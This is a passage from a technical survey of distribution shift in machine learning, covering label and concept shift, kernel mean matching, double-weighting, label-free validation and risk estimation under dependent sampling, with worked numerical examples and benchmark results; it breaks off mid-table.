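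Many of the networks started from weights trained on a large photo collection or from relatives of the language model BERT, and they still performed much worse in the target than in the source. Pretraining the language models further on unlabelled text from the target did not help with reviews or online comments, possibly because BERT had already learned from similar text. A larger pretrained model may produce features that differ less between source and target, leaving less for alignment to correct. But changed class frequencies limit alignment regardless of the model's size, so better features don't make it safe to force the two distributions to match.

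## When the relation between inputs and labels changes, or new inputs appear

Importance weighting assumes that p(y|x) stays the same, and feature alignment assumes that some transformation makes the labels match. Unlabelled target inputs cannot confirm either assumption, because the same p_target(x) can occur with any p(y|x).

Suppose a vibration reading is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in both source and target, and in the source a reading above 5 means a fault. The same rule holds in one possible target, but in another the machines are pumps that stall, so a reading below 5 means a fault. The source classifier makes no errors in the first target and is always wrong in the second. The density ratio is 1 everywhere in both, so reweighting changes nothing. As in the counterexample to feature alignment, any classifier's error rates on the two targets add up to 100%.

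*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that the problem is unlearnable unless some relevant conditions are the same in the training data and the unlabelled data. The choice of which condition to assume unchanged matters even when several fit the data equally well. For example, suppose an alarm sounds for 80% of faulty machines and 20% of healthy ones, and half the source machines are faulty. In the target, the alarm sounds for 32% of machines.

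| Assumption | Faulty, given an alarm | Faulty, given no alarm | Faulty overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80% | 20% | 39% |
| Label shift | 50% | 6% | 20% |

Both rows reproduce the 32% exactly, so a million more unlabelled readings wouldn't help the user choose between them.

### How an unmeasured variable causes concept shift

Let c be a variable that affects the label but is missing from the inputs. Even if p(y|x, c) is the same everywhere, the classifier only meets its average over c:

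$$p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\,p_{\text{target}}(c\mid x)$$

If the distribution of c among people with the same x differs between the source and the target, then p(y|x) changes. Suppose a model predicts high income from census records, and c is fluency in English, which x does not include. Among managers with a degree, 80% of fluent speakers and 40% of the others have a high income. If 95% of these managers are fluent in the source and 30% in the target, the share with a high income falls from 78% to 52%. Weights that depend only on x can't correct this, because these managers all have the same x and so get the same weight.

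Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a real case of this kind in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained a classifier on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, where Spanish is the main language. Adding English proficiency to the inputs raised the accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the variables worth recording depend on the target.

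Recording c turns the concept shift into covariate shift, but some of the weights can still be large. In the invented example, managers who aren't fluent make up 5% of the group in the source and 70% in the target, so each of them would need a weight of 14 within that group.

### What shift tests detect

A shift test checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same input distribution. The MMD test first computes the MMD between the source and target samples. It then pools the inputs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of 1,000 splits give an MMD at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 1%.

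A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to separate source from target on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can beat guessing except by luck. With 1,000 held-out inputs, half from each sample, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. Inspecting the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target may also reveal what changed.

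A small p-value is evidence that p(x) has changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. With 100,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy of 50.3% is statistically significant, although a shift that small would rarely matter.

A large shift does not always reduce accuracy. If the inputs include the date, a classifier can separate last year's source data from this year's target data perfectly, even if the date is unrelated to faults. The target data can also be easier to classify than the source data. The earlier fault classifier, which does better at low load, has an error of 9% when 80% of the data come from low load. If that share rises to 95%, a test will detect the shift, but the error falls to 6%.

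Liu and colleagues took five datasets that researchers often use to compare demographic groups, trained a model on the largest group in each, and tested it on the smallest. In one dataset, these groups were white men and non-white women. The model's error on the smallest group was only slightly higher than that of the best model for that group. They concluded that p(y|x) was largely the same across the two groups and that the input shifts were mild.

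Conversely, in the example of the stalling pumps, both tests correctly find no change in p(x), but the classifier is always wrong.

### Splitting an accuracy drop with target labels

With some labelled target examples, the user can estimate how much of an accuracy drop comes from the inputs and how much from a change in p(y|x). Suppose 80% of the fault classifier's source examples are at low load, compared with 30% of its target examples. Its source error is 9%, and weighting the source errors to match the target loads predicts a target error of 19%. If the labelled target examples show an error of 26%, the change in inputs accounts for 10 points of the 17-point increase, and a change in p(y|x) accounts for the other 7.

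This simple split depends on importance weights, which can be enormous. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a decomposition called DISDE, which Liu and colleagues used for their census study. It compares source and target on a shared distribution, which is concentrated on inputs that are reasonably common in both:

$$p_{\text{shared}}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_{\text{source}}(x)\,p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)+p_{\text{target}}(x)}$$

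To imitate this distribution, the user weights source examples in proportion to p_target/(p_source + p_target) and target examples in proportion to p_source/(p_source + p_target). Neither weight can exceed 1 before rescaling. Both weights come from a classifier that separates source from target examples.

Let r_source(x) and r_target(x) be the classifier's expected loss at input x under the source and target labels. The increase in loss then has three parts:

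$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[r_{\text{source}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[r_{\text{source}}]}_{\text{harder inputs, common in the source}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[r_{\text{target}}-r_{\text{source}}]}_{\text{change in }p(y\mid x)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[r_{\text{target}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[r_{\text{target}}]}_{\text{inputs rare or absent in the source}}$$

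Suppose the target error in the machine example is still 5% at low load but has risen from 25% to 35% at high load, which gives the 26% above. The shared distribution is 58% low load and 42% high load, and the three parts are 4.3, 4.2 and 8.5 points. The change in p(y|x) accounts for 4.2 of the 17 points, compared with 7 in the simple split. Both calculations are correct, but the simple split measures the change over the target's mix of loads, where high load is more common. The percentage of a drop attributed to concept shift therefore depends on the mix of inputs used for the comparison.

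A few labels allow only a rough estimate. With 200 labelled target examples, the standard error of the middle part here would be between 2 and 3 points, more than half the estimate itself. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 examples from California and 4,000 from each target in their case study.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the inputs where p(y|x) had changed most. They trained one model on source labels and another on target labels, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to the difference between their predictions. Between California and Puerto Rico, the largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as management and education, which suggested English proficiency as a missing variable. Adding 250 labelled examples from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico.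 They describe this as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and identifying the group already required target labels.

### How common concept shift is in tabular data

The benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the US census and from traffic records. They compared 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, and applied DISDE to the best gradient-boosted tree model for each pair of source and target. In 169 pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction instead says that concept shift was the main cause in 80%.)

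The table shows eight of the pairs. The last column is the R² of a straight line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across all algorithms and settings.

| Source and target | Prediction | Drop in points | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| California to South Dakota | Income | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
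| New York to Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older people | Income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Almost all of the natural shifts Liu and colleagues examined came largely from changes in p(y|x), so they created the last shift by sampling Californians by age. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well only in the last two rows. Among the other six, R² doesn't closely follow the share of concept shift, since the taxi data have both the highest share and the highest R².

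These percentages describe large drops in a few datasets, and many of the pairs come from the same census, so they don't measure how often concept shift occurs in general. Liu and colleagues think it is common in tabular data because important variables are missing, and less likely in images and text, where the input contains most of what a person needs to choose the label. By the same reasoning, a model that uses many relevant sensors on a machine should have less concept shift than an income model that uses nine census variables, but they did not test this.

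*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the census experiments to 7,650 natural shifts between regions. According to the paper, the source data may reveal little about the target under concept shift. To address this, its method encodes each record with a language model and adds background information about the region, which can partly substitute for the missing variables.

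*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, chosen partly because well-tuned tree models lose a statistically significant amount of accuracy on them. The losses ranged from 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in a new region to 34.49 for predicting students' answers in new schools. Across the 15 tasks and 19 methods, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Source accuracy and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy.

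This looks like evidence for label shift, but the class frequencies also change when p(x) or p(y|x) changes, and the 15 tasks provide only 15 changes in class frequency to compare. Gardner and colleagues expect almost all real shifts to be an unknown mixture of all three kinds. The strong correlation between source and target accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict WhyShift, because TableShift pools tasks of different difficulty, while WhyShift compares models within one source-target pair.

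No method in TableShift consistently beat ordinary training, and methods meant to resist label shift did not remove the link between class frequencies and accuracy loss. However, the methods received no target data, so the comparison did not test corrections that use unlabelled target inputs.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the source's classes in new proportions:

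$$p_{\text{target}}(x)=\sum_y w(y)\,p_{\text{source}}(y)\,p_{\text{source}}(x\mid y),\qquad w(y)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{p_{\text{source}}(y)}$$

The user looks for class weights w(y) that make the two sides match. Wen, Betken and Hang (2023) note in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* that the solution is unique if the class distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

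One approach uses kernel mean matching with one weight per class instead of one per example. Another first reduces each input to a few numbers, such as a classifier's predictions. In the alarm example, the input is already a single yes or no, so the fault rate π solves 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.32, which gives 20%. With 1,000 target machines, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the alarm sounded for 55% of faulty machines and 45% of healthy ones, the standard error would be about 16 points, because the two classes would look nearly the same.

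Wen and colleagues match class frequencies instead of inputs. Dividing the mixture equation by p_source(x) shows that the density ratio is Σ_j w(j)p_source(j|x). The source frequency of class y is the average of p_source(y|x) over the source, and changing to an average over the target means dividing by this ratio:

$$p_{\text{source}}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{target}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p_{\text{source}}(j\mid x)}\right]$$

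The method solves one equation per class, however many dimensions the inputs have. For the alarm, the weights are 0.4 for faulty machines and 1.6 for healthy ones. The right-hand side for faulty machines is then 0.32 × 0.8/0.64 + 0.68 × 0.2/1.36 = 0.5, as it should be. The method needs accurate class probabilities, which Wen and colleagues estimate with kernel logistic regression. They report better estimates of class frequencies and higher accuracy than earlier methods, especially with many classes.

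To correct the classifier, the user multiplies each source class probability by w(y) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This requires no retraining, but it fails if p(x|y) has changed. If the alarm now sounds for 30% of healthy machines, an alarm rate of 32% means only 4% of machines are faulty, but the correction still puts the figure at 20%.

The user can sometimes detect this failure when the inputs are more detailed. Label shift requires the target input distribution to be a mixture of the source class distributions, so if no set of weights gives a good match, the label-shift assumption is wrong. Covariate shift can't be checked this way because it allows any target input distribution that satisfies overlap.

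### When the classes themselves change

The matching problem can include changes in p(x|y) if the user limits the form of those changes. For example, the user can assume that a new sensor adds the same offset to every reading, then choose the offset and the class weights together to minimize the MMD between the adjusted training sample and the target sample.

In the earlier sensor example, healthy readings average 2 and faulty ones 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the target readings have a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 2.44. A fault rate of 10% with no offset fits both numbers, and so does a fault rate of 90% with an offset of −3.2. The readings would have a long right tail in the first case and a long left tail in the second. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel compares entire distributions, so it can distinguish the two cases with enough data.

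This stops working if each class can have its own offset. A fault rate of 90%, with healthy readings moved up by 4 and faulty ones down by 4, produces the same target distribution as a fault rate of 10% with no offsets. The two explanations give opposite predictions for every reading. The user therefore has to assume that large changes within a class are unlikely, and no unlabelled sample can test that assumption.

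A few target labels allow weaker assumptions. Zhang, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching*, address regression with several sources and a small labelled target sample, where both p(x) and p(y|x) may change. For each source, they train a model that generates random outcomes for a given input. They then combine the outcomes from K sources as

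$$\beta_0+\beta_1Y^{(1)}+\dots+\beta_KY^{(K)}$$

and choose the coefficients so that the distribution of the combination fits the labelled target outcomes. The measure of fit, for an observed outcome y and independent draws Z and Z′ from the combination, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|y-Z|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|Z-Z'|$$

The first term is lower for draws close to y, and the second keeps the draws from collapsing to a single value. The true distribution has the lowest average score over cases. The method uses the fitted combination to relabel the source inputs, then adds the relabeled inputs to the target data. It can also weight them by the density ratio.

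The method assumes that one set of coefficients works at every input. If this assumption fails, some error remains however much data the user has. Zhang and colleagues include this error in their error bound as transfer bias. Their main simulation avoids the problem for the average outcome because the target curve is one of the source curves divided by three and shifted down.

The test on real data is more informative. The task was to predict the number of monthly users of an app in each country, on two device platforms, using data on four other apps. The best model trained only on the target app had a mean squared error of 5.72 on one platform and 5.01 on the other, on a logarithmic scale. With the relabelled source data, the best results were 4.07 and 3.77. On the first platform, all three competing transfer methods did worse than the best target-only model, one of them by a factor of 24,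 which is a clear case of negative transfer even though some target labels were available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to classification, but they did not test this.

### Lowering confidence away from the source

An uncertain prediction may be safest for target inputs that the source lacks. Robust covariate-shift methods multiply a classifier's log odds by the inverse density ratio, p_source(x)/p_target(x). For example, a ratio of 0.1 reduces log odds of 3 to 0.3, which lowers the predicted probability from 95% to 57%. Where the source has no examples, the classifier gives every class the same probability.

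Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, point out that this approach has the opposite weakness to importance weighting. The inverse ratio is very large for inputs that are common in the source and rare in the target, which makes the classifier overconfident there. The approach also requires that every source input can occur in the target, which reverses the usual overlap condition.

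### Weighting both source and target

Segovia-Martín and colleagues combine the two approaches. They give source examples a weight β(x) and target inputs a weight α(x), with a cap C:

$$\beta(x)=\min\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)},\,C\right),\qquad \alpha(x)=\min\!\left(C\,\frac{p_{\text{source}}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(x)},\,1\right)$$

With these weights, α(x)p_target(x) = β(x)p_source(x) at every input, so the weighted source matches the weighted target even where overlap fails. Capping only the source weights leaves a mismatch with the target, which double-weighting avoids by reducing the target's weight at the inputs where the cap would apply.

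Take the earlier case in which the source is 80% low load and 20% high load, and the target is 30% low load, 60% high load and 10% overload. With a cap of 2:

| | Low load | High load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source weight β | 0.375 | 2 | – |
| Target weight α | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

High load now contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on the source side and 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4 on the target side. Without the cap, its source weight would be 3. The cap raises the effective sample size of 1,000 source examples from about 420 to about 540, but the classifier is less confident at high load and doesn't favor any label under overload.

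When the densities are unknown, a generalized form of KMM finds both sets of weights from n source inputs xᵢ and m target inputs zⱼ:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_j\alpha_j\Phi(z_j)-\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i\Phi(x_i)\Big\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\beta_i\le\frac{B}{\sqrt D},\quad 0\le\alpha_j\le1,\quad\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i-\frac1m\sum_j\alpha_j\Big|\le\varepsilon,\quad\lVert\alpha-\mathbf 1\rVert\le\Big(1-\frac1{\sqrt D}\Big)\sqrt m$$

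The last constraint prevents the useless solution in which all weights are zero. With D = 1, it forces every αⱼ to equal 1, which gives ordinary KMM. With D = 4, the cap on source weights is halved and up to a quarter of the target inputs can have zero weight. The problem is still a convex quadratic program, with m extra variables.

The classifier then minimizes its worst-case expected loss over all labelling rules that roughly agree with the weighted source averages. Target inputs with a weight near zero have almost no effect on those averages, so the averages barely constrain their labels in the worst case. The weights affect the predicted probabilities directly, but change the most probable label only through the fitted parameters.

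The theory replaces B²/n in the usual error bound with B²/(Dn), as if the source sample were D times larger. B is the largest true weight, so this result requires overlap. Weights with a fixed cap C don't need overlap, but the bound then applies only to the down-weighted target, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on the inputs that the method down-weights.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues tested the method on 16 artificial shifts in four datasets and on five pairs of newsgroup topics, where the target messages came from a different time. The table shows the average classification errors.

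| Method | Artificial shifts | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio weights | 30.6% | 40.4% |
| Relative weights (RuLSIF) | 23.5% | 40.2% |
| Robust method | 27.7% | 41.2% |
| KMM | 25.6% | 38.4% |
| Double-weighting | 23.0% | 17.0% |

Double-weighting had the lowest error or tied for it in 17 of the 21 tests, and RuLSIF was ahead in the other four. On the artificial shifts, double-weighting's average advantage over RuLSIF was only half a point. Those shifts may have been mild, since they were created with sampling probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on either side of a median. If both sides appeared in both samples, no true weight exceeded about 2.3.

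The newsgroup improvement is much larger, but it may not come from the weights alone. The method also uses a different kind of classifier, with a separate penalty for each feature, and these tests had 1,000 features and only 1,000 training examples. The comparison on real data doesn't include that classifier without weights, or any unadapted classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from double-weighting and how much from the training method.

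## Choosing and checking a method without target labels

Every method described so far has settings that affect the result, such as KMM's kernel width, the cap on the weights or the number of new features in TCA. Practitioners would normally choose them by cross-validation, but the target data have no labels.

Validating on held-out source data can lead to the wrong choice. For the alarm described earlier, which must use one threshold at two loads, it would lead us to choose a threshold of 1, although a threshold of 2 has less than half the target error.

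*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how researchers had validated their own adaptation methods. Some described no procedure, some fixed the settings in advance, and some tuned on source labels or even on target labels. Tuning on target labels overstates what a user without those labels could achieve.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller published in 2007, applies the importance-weighting identity to held-out losses. The procedure has five steps:

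1. Estimate a weight for every labelled source example from the source and target inputs.
2. Divide the source examples into, say, five folds.
3. For each candidate setting, train on four folds and record the losses on the fifth, repeating until every example has been held out once.
4. Multiply each held-out loss by its example's weight and average the results.
5. Keep the setting with the lowest average and retrain on all the source data.

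The score of a setting is therefore

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f^{(-i)}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where f^(−i) is the classifier trained without the fold that contains example i. In the alarm example, the weights of 0.375 and 3.5 turn the source errors of the two thresholds, 6.7% and 26.7%, into 23.3% and 10%, so the procedure picks the right one. The first step uses no labels, so it can come before the split. This suits KMM, which gives no weights to examples outside the optimization.

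With the true weights, the score is unbiased under covariate shift and overlap. The held-out example was not used to train f^(−i), so its expected weighted loss equals the target risk of f^(−i). However, f^(−i) is trained on only four fifths of the data, so it is usually slightly worse than the final classifier.

Large weights make the score noisy. With 1,000 source examples, an example with a weight of 50 adds 5 percentage points to the error estimate of every candidate that misclassifies it, so the comparison between two settings can depend on one label.

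Comparing many settings makes the one with the lowest estimated error look better than it is. In the earlier fault classifier example, the weighted error estimate had a standard error of 2.4 points. If 20 settings were equally good and their estimates had independent errors of that size, the lowest estimate would be about 4.5 points too low on average, so a true error of 19% would appear as 14.5%. In practice the settings share held-out examples, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, and the bias is usually smaller.

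Errors in the weights are harder to notice. If the estimated weights underrepresent part of the target distribution, weighted training and weighted validation both underrepresent it too. Comparing several sets of weights is also circular, because validation with one set tends to favour the classifier trained with that set.

*KMM-CP* avoids this circularity by choosing the kernel width without using losses. It tries five widths between 0.01 and 2 times the median distance between inputs. For each width, it makes the random splits of the MMD test, and it keeps the width at which the observed MMD lies the most standard deviations above the values from the splits. These standardized values are comparable across widths, unlike raw MMD values. The chosen width makes the shift easiest to detect, but it may not be the one that best corrects the loss.

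### Deep embedded validation and scores without weights

Deep embedded validation (2019) computes importance weights from a model's features instead of the raw inputs and, according to Lalou and colleagues, adds a strategy for reducing the variance. The weights are also smaller if the source and target overlap more in their features than in their inputs.

A standard way to reduce the variance of a weighted average uses the fact that the true weights average 1 over the source. If they average more than 1 in a particular sample, that sample contains too many heavily weighted examples, and the estimate needs a correction:

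$$\hat R_{\text{corrected}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i-c\left(\frac1n\sum_i w_i-1\right),\qquad c=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w\ell,\,w)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}$$

For the fault classifier at two loads, c is 0.27. If the sample's weights average 1.05, the correction lowers the error estimate by 1.4 points. Over many samples, it reduces the standard error from 2.4 to 2.2 points. It doesn't change the estimate when KMM weights sum exactly to n, since these already average 1.

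Weights in the feature space cannot show that alignment has swapped the classes. In the earlier counterexample, the aligned features match exactly, so every weight is 1 and the validation score equals the source error, which is zero.

Other scores use no weights. Prediction entropy is best for the setting with the most confident target predictions, so it gives a good score to a classifier that is confidently wrong. Circular validation adapts from source to target, predicts the target labels, and then adapts back to the source using those predictions as labels. Its score is the share of true source labels recovered. In the counterexample, adapting back reverses the swap and recovers every source label, so circular validation also gives a perfect score.

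### What SKADA-Bench found under realistic tuning

SKADA-Bench compares 20 methods that work on fixed features, including seven weighting methods, on 51 source-target pairs from eight real datasets. The datasets cover office objects, household objects, handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, product reviews, mushrooms, phishing websites and brain signals. For most of the image and text data, a pretrained network turned each item into features, which the benchmark then reduced to 50 or 100.

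The benchmark holds out 20% of the data from both domains for the final test and repeats this with five random splits. It splits the remaining 80% further and uses one of several label-free scores to choose the adaptation method's settings. The method uses labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. A version tuned on target labels serves as a reference.

The table shows a selection of methods. The average accuracies and counts are calculated from the benchmark's results for each dataset, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

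| Method | Average rank | Average accuracy | Datasets above / equal to / below no adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear optimal transport | 4.06 | 71% | 6 / 2 / 0 |
| CORAL | 5.08 | 69% | 5 / 3 / 0 |
| Weights from a domain classifier | 8.75 | 65% | 3 / 1 / 4 |
| Nearest-neighbour weights | 9.15 | 64% | 0 / 4 / 4 |
| KLIEP | 10.56 | 65% | 1 / 6 / 1 |
| No adaptation | 10.66 | 65% | – |
| KMM | 11.74 | 64% | 2 / 1 / 5 |
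| Weights from two densities | 12.20 | 65% | 0 / 5 / 3 |
| Weights from two fitted normals | 16.45 | 39% | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| TCA | 17.58 | 32% | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Trained on target labels | 1.55 | 87% | 8 / 0 / 0 |

Linear optimal transport treats both samples as normally distributed and finds the linear map that turns one into the other. This method and CORAL were the safest choices on average, and neither did worse than no adaptation on any of the eight datasets.

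Adaptation lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. All 20 methods together have 153 results, each for one method on one dataset. Accuracy was higher than without adaptation in 45 of them, the same in 32 and lower in 76. For the seven weighting methods, it was higher in 7, the same in 23 and lower in 26.

KMM raised accuracy on the newsgroup posts from 59% to 70% but lowered it on the product reviews from 70% to 57%. Its average rank was slightly worse than that of no adaptation. Small differences in rank mean little, however, since nearest-neighbour weighting ranked above no adaptation without being more accurate on any dataset.

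Lalou and colleagues suggest that the image datasets lack overlap, so tuning often selects settings that make the weights nearly equal. That would explain why KLIEP matched the unadapted classifier almost everywhere. They describe weighting as fairly robust to negative transfer, but KMM's 13-point loss on the reviews and the results for two fitted normals are exceptions.

On the simulated data, the best method depended on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, the unadapted classifier had an accuracy of 88%, KMM 89% and CORAL 74%. When the distribution of inputs within each class changed, the unadapted classifier had 66%, KMM 64% and CORAL 76%. The base classifier was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which was flexible enough to do well on both source and target data. With a linear classifier, the weighting methods did significantly better than no adaptation, as the theory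 of misspecified models predicts.

A better model can also help more than adaptation. On the handwritten digits, linear optimal transport was the best of the 20 methods at 64%, but a small convolutional network trained on the source images reached 85% without adaptation.

When tuned with target labels, several methods significantly outperformed the unadapted classifier on every dataset. KMM and two versions of optimal transport lost up to 10% in accuracy when tuned without those labels. Lalou and colleagues attribute this loss to how many settings these methods have or how sensitive they are to those settings.

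Even the realistic results are slightly optimistic, because the benchmark uses target labels to choose which label-free score to report for each method. It reports the one that gave the highest average target accuracy, which was circular validation for ten of the 20 methods, including KMM.

Across all the validation splits, the correlation between score and target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation and 0.56 for importance-weighted validation. It was at most 0.06 for prediction entropy and for deep embedded validation, the variance-reduced successor to importance-weighted validation. Even when circular or importance-weighted validation gave a nearly perfect score, target accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

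These correlations pool all the datasets, so a score can have a high correlation just by separating easy datasets from hard ones. A user has only one dataset and needs to tell good settings from bad ones on it. The correlations may therefore overstate how useful the better scores are for tuning.

### Estimating the target error of a finished classifier

Sometimes the classifier is already fixed and the user only wants to know how well it will work in the target. Yu and Szepesvári had this use of KMM in mind for cases where retraining is impractical. A fixed classifier's loss depends only on x and y, so the distribution of the loss given x stays the same under covariate shift. KMM can therefore estimate the average loss in the target as it would the average of any other outcome. Its weights depend only on the inputs, so the same weights can be used to evaluate any classifier.

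Serov, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2026), in *Kernel mean matching enhances risk estimation under spatial distribution shifts*, set out the procedure for maps and tissue images. They train a model on 70% of the source data and compute its loss on each remaining example. They then use KMM to weight the held-out inputs to match the target inputs, with weights that sum to exactly n, and average the weighted losses. The squared kernel width is the median squared distance between held-out inputs divided by log n. With 1,000 examples, the kernel is about 2.6 times narrower than under the usual median rule.

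They compared KMM with no weighting, with dividing two estimated densities, and with weights from a gradient-boosted classifier. In the simulated data, source and target were usually mixtures of many clusters in two to four dimensions, with 10,000 points each and 100 repetitions. Some scenarios tested a shift in both directions, for instance training on the lower half of the region and testing on all of it, then training on all of it and testing on the lower half. The real data were records of three plant species in Finland with 19 climate variables, and the positions of immune cells in 78 images of tumours.

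Serov and colleagues measured the percentage error of the risk estimate, so an estimate of 15% for a true error of 20% is off by 25%. They report that KMM reduced this error by 12.3% to 86.5% compared with the alternatives in high-dimensional settings. Elsewhere they report a reduction of up to 50% compared with density-based weights. The simulations had at most four dimensions, though, and the real inputs went through a dimension reduction first. They also selected real source-target pairs in which the source was clustered and the target more spread out, so the results may not carry over to other shifts.

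### Readings from a running process

The usual guarantees for KMM assume independent examples, but consecutive readings from a machine are often nearly the same. A sensor that records once a second produces 3,600 readings an hour, but the machine may pass through only a few conditions in that time. Treating the readings as independent makes the error estimate look far more precise than it is.

The loss in precision depends on the autocorrelation ρₖ, the correlation between values k steps apart. The equivalent number of independent readings is

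$$n_{\text{ind}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac kn\right)\rho_k}$$

If the autocorrelation is 0.9 after one step and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 10,000 readings are equivalent to about 530 independent ones. At 0.99, they are equivalent to about 50. This reduction comes from repetition over time, and uneven weights cause a separate one.

Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, extended the bound for independent samples to such data. If the true weights never exceed B and the losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of KMM's risk estimate is at most

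$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(6/\delta)}{2n}}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(6/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{ind}}}}+\text{a matching term}$$

The first part comes from randomness in the labels and still shrinks as the full number of readings grows. The second comes from seeing the same conditions repeatedly. For 10,000 readings equivalent to 500 independent ones, with B = 5 and 95% confidence, the first part is 0.08 and the second is 0.35. The matching term grows with the norm of the expected loss and also uses reduced sample sizes.

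The proof requires the readings to follow a stable pattern over time, with the dependence between them fading exponentially as they get further apart. It also requires that, once the inputs are known, the losses deviate from their expected values independently of one another. A hidden fault lasting an hour would violate this second condition, because it would raise the loss on every reading in that hour.

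The bound itself is too loose to use. In a synthetic test, it gave margins above 5 for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Zaytsev and colleagues therefore also propose an approximate 95% interval:

$$\hat R\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big[w(\ell-\hat R)\big]}{n_{\text{ind}}}}$$

To find n_ind, they model the expected loss as a Gaussian process, a random smooth function of the inputs, and estimate from source data how quickly it varies. This rate matters because the loss can change faster than the inputs. Suppose a single input has an autocorrelation of 0.9 after one step. The loss's autocorrelation is 0.89 if the loss varies over a distance of five times the input's standard deviation, but 0.48 if it varies over a third of the standard deviation. In the second case, the same readings contain much more information about the average loss.

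In the synthetic test, intervals that ignored dependence contained the true risk in 85% of 300 trials, compared with 97% for the corrected intervals. The tests on real data used a fixed random forest and 250 stretches of data from each of three monitoring networks. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the observed target risk.

| Data and shift | Dependence ignored | Corrected for the loss | Corrected for the inputs alone |
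|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-particle pollution, later years | 90.0% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Ozone, new stations | 74.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% |
| Weather, new stations | 50.4% | 71.2% | 88.4% |

The last column uses the autocorrelation of the inputs themselves, which is simpler and gives wider intervals. For ozone, they were 1.8 times as wide as those in the middle column. The extra width seems reasonable, given how far the narrower intervals fell short on two of the three datasets. No version was adequate for the weather stations. Widening an interval doesn't move its centre, so it doesn't remove bias from poor overlap or concept shift.

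The same study also weakens the case for using KMM to estimate risk. In a separate comparison on the three networks, weights from logistic regression always gave the most accurate risk estimates. KMM was more accurate than no weighting for ozone but less accurate for weather and fine particles. It did give the best estimates of the average outcome on all three networks, so matching the inputs well evidently doesn't guarantee a good estimate of every quantity.

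Another experiment shows how the effective sample size of the weights can mislead. Zaytsev and colleagues used real housing data with simulated outcomes, drew 256 source and 256 target examples, and increased the shift between them in steps. They capped KMM's weights at 10.

| Shift | Effective sample size, exact weights | Effective sample size, KMM | Error without weights | Error, exact weights | Error, KMM |
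|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 218 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
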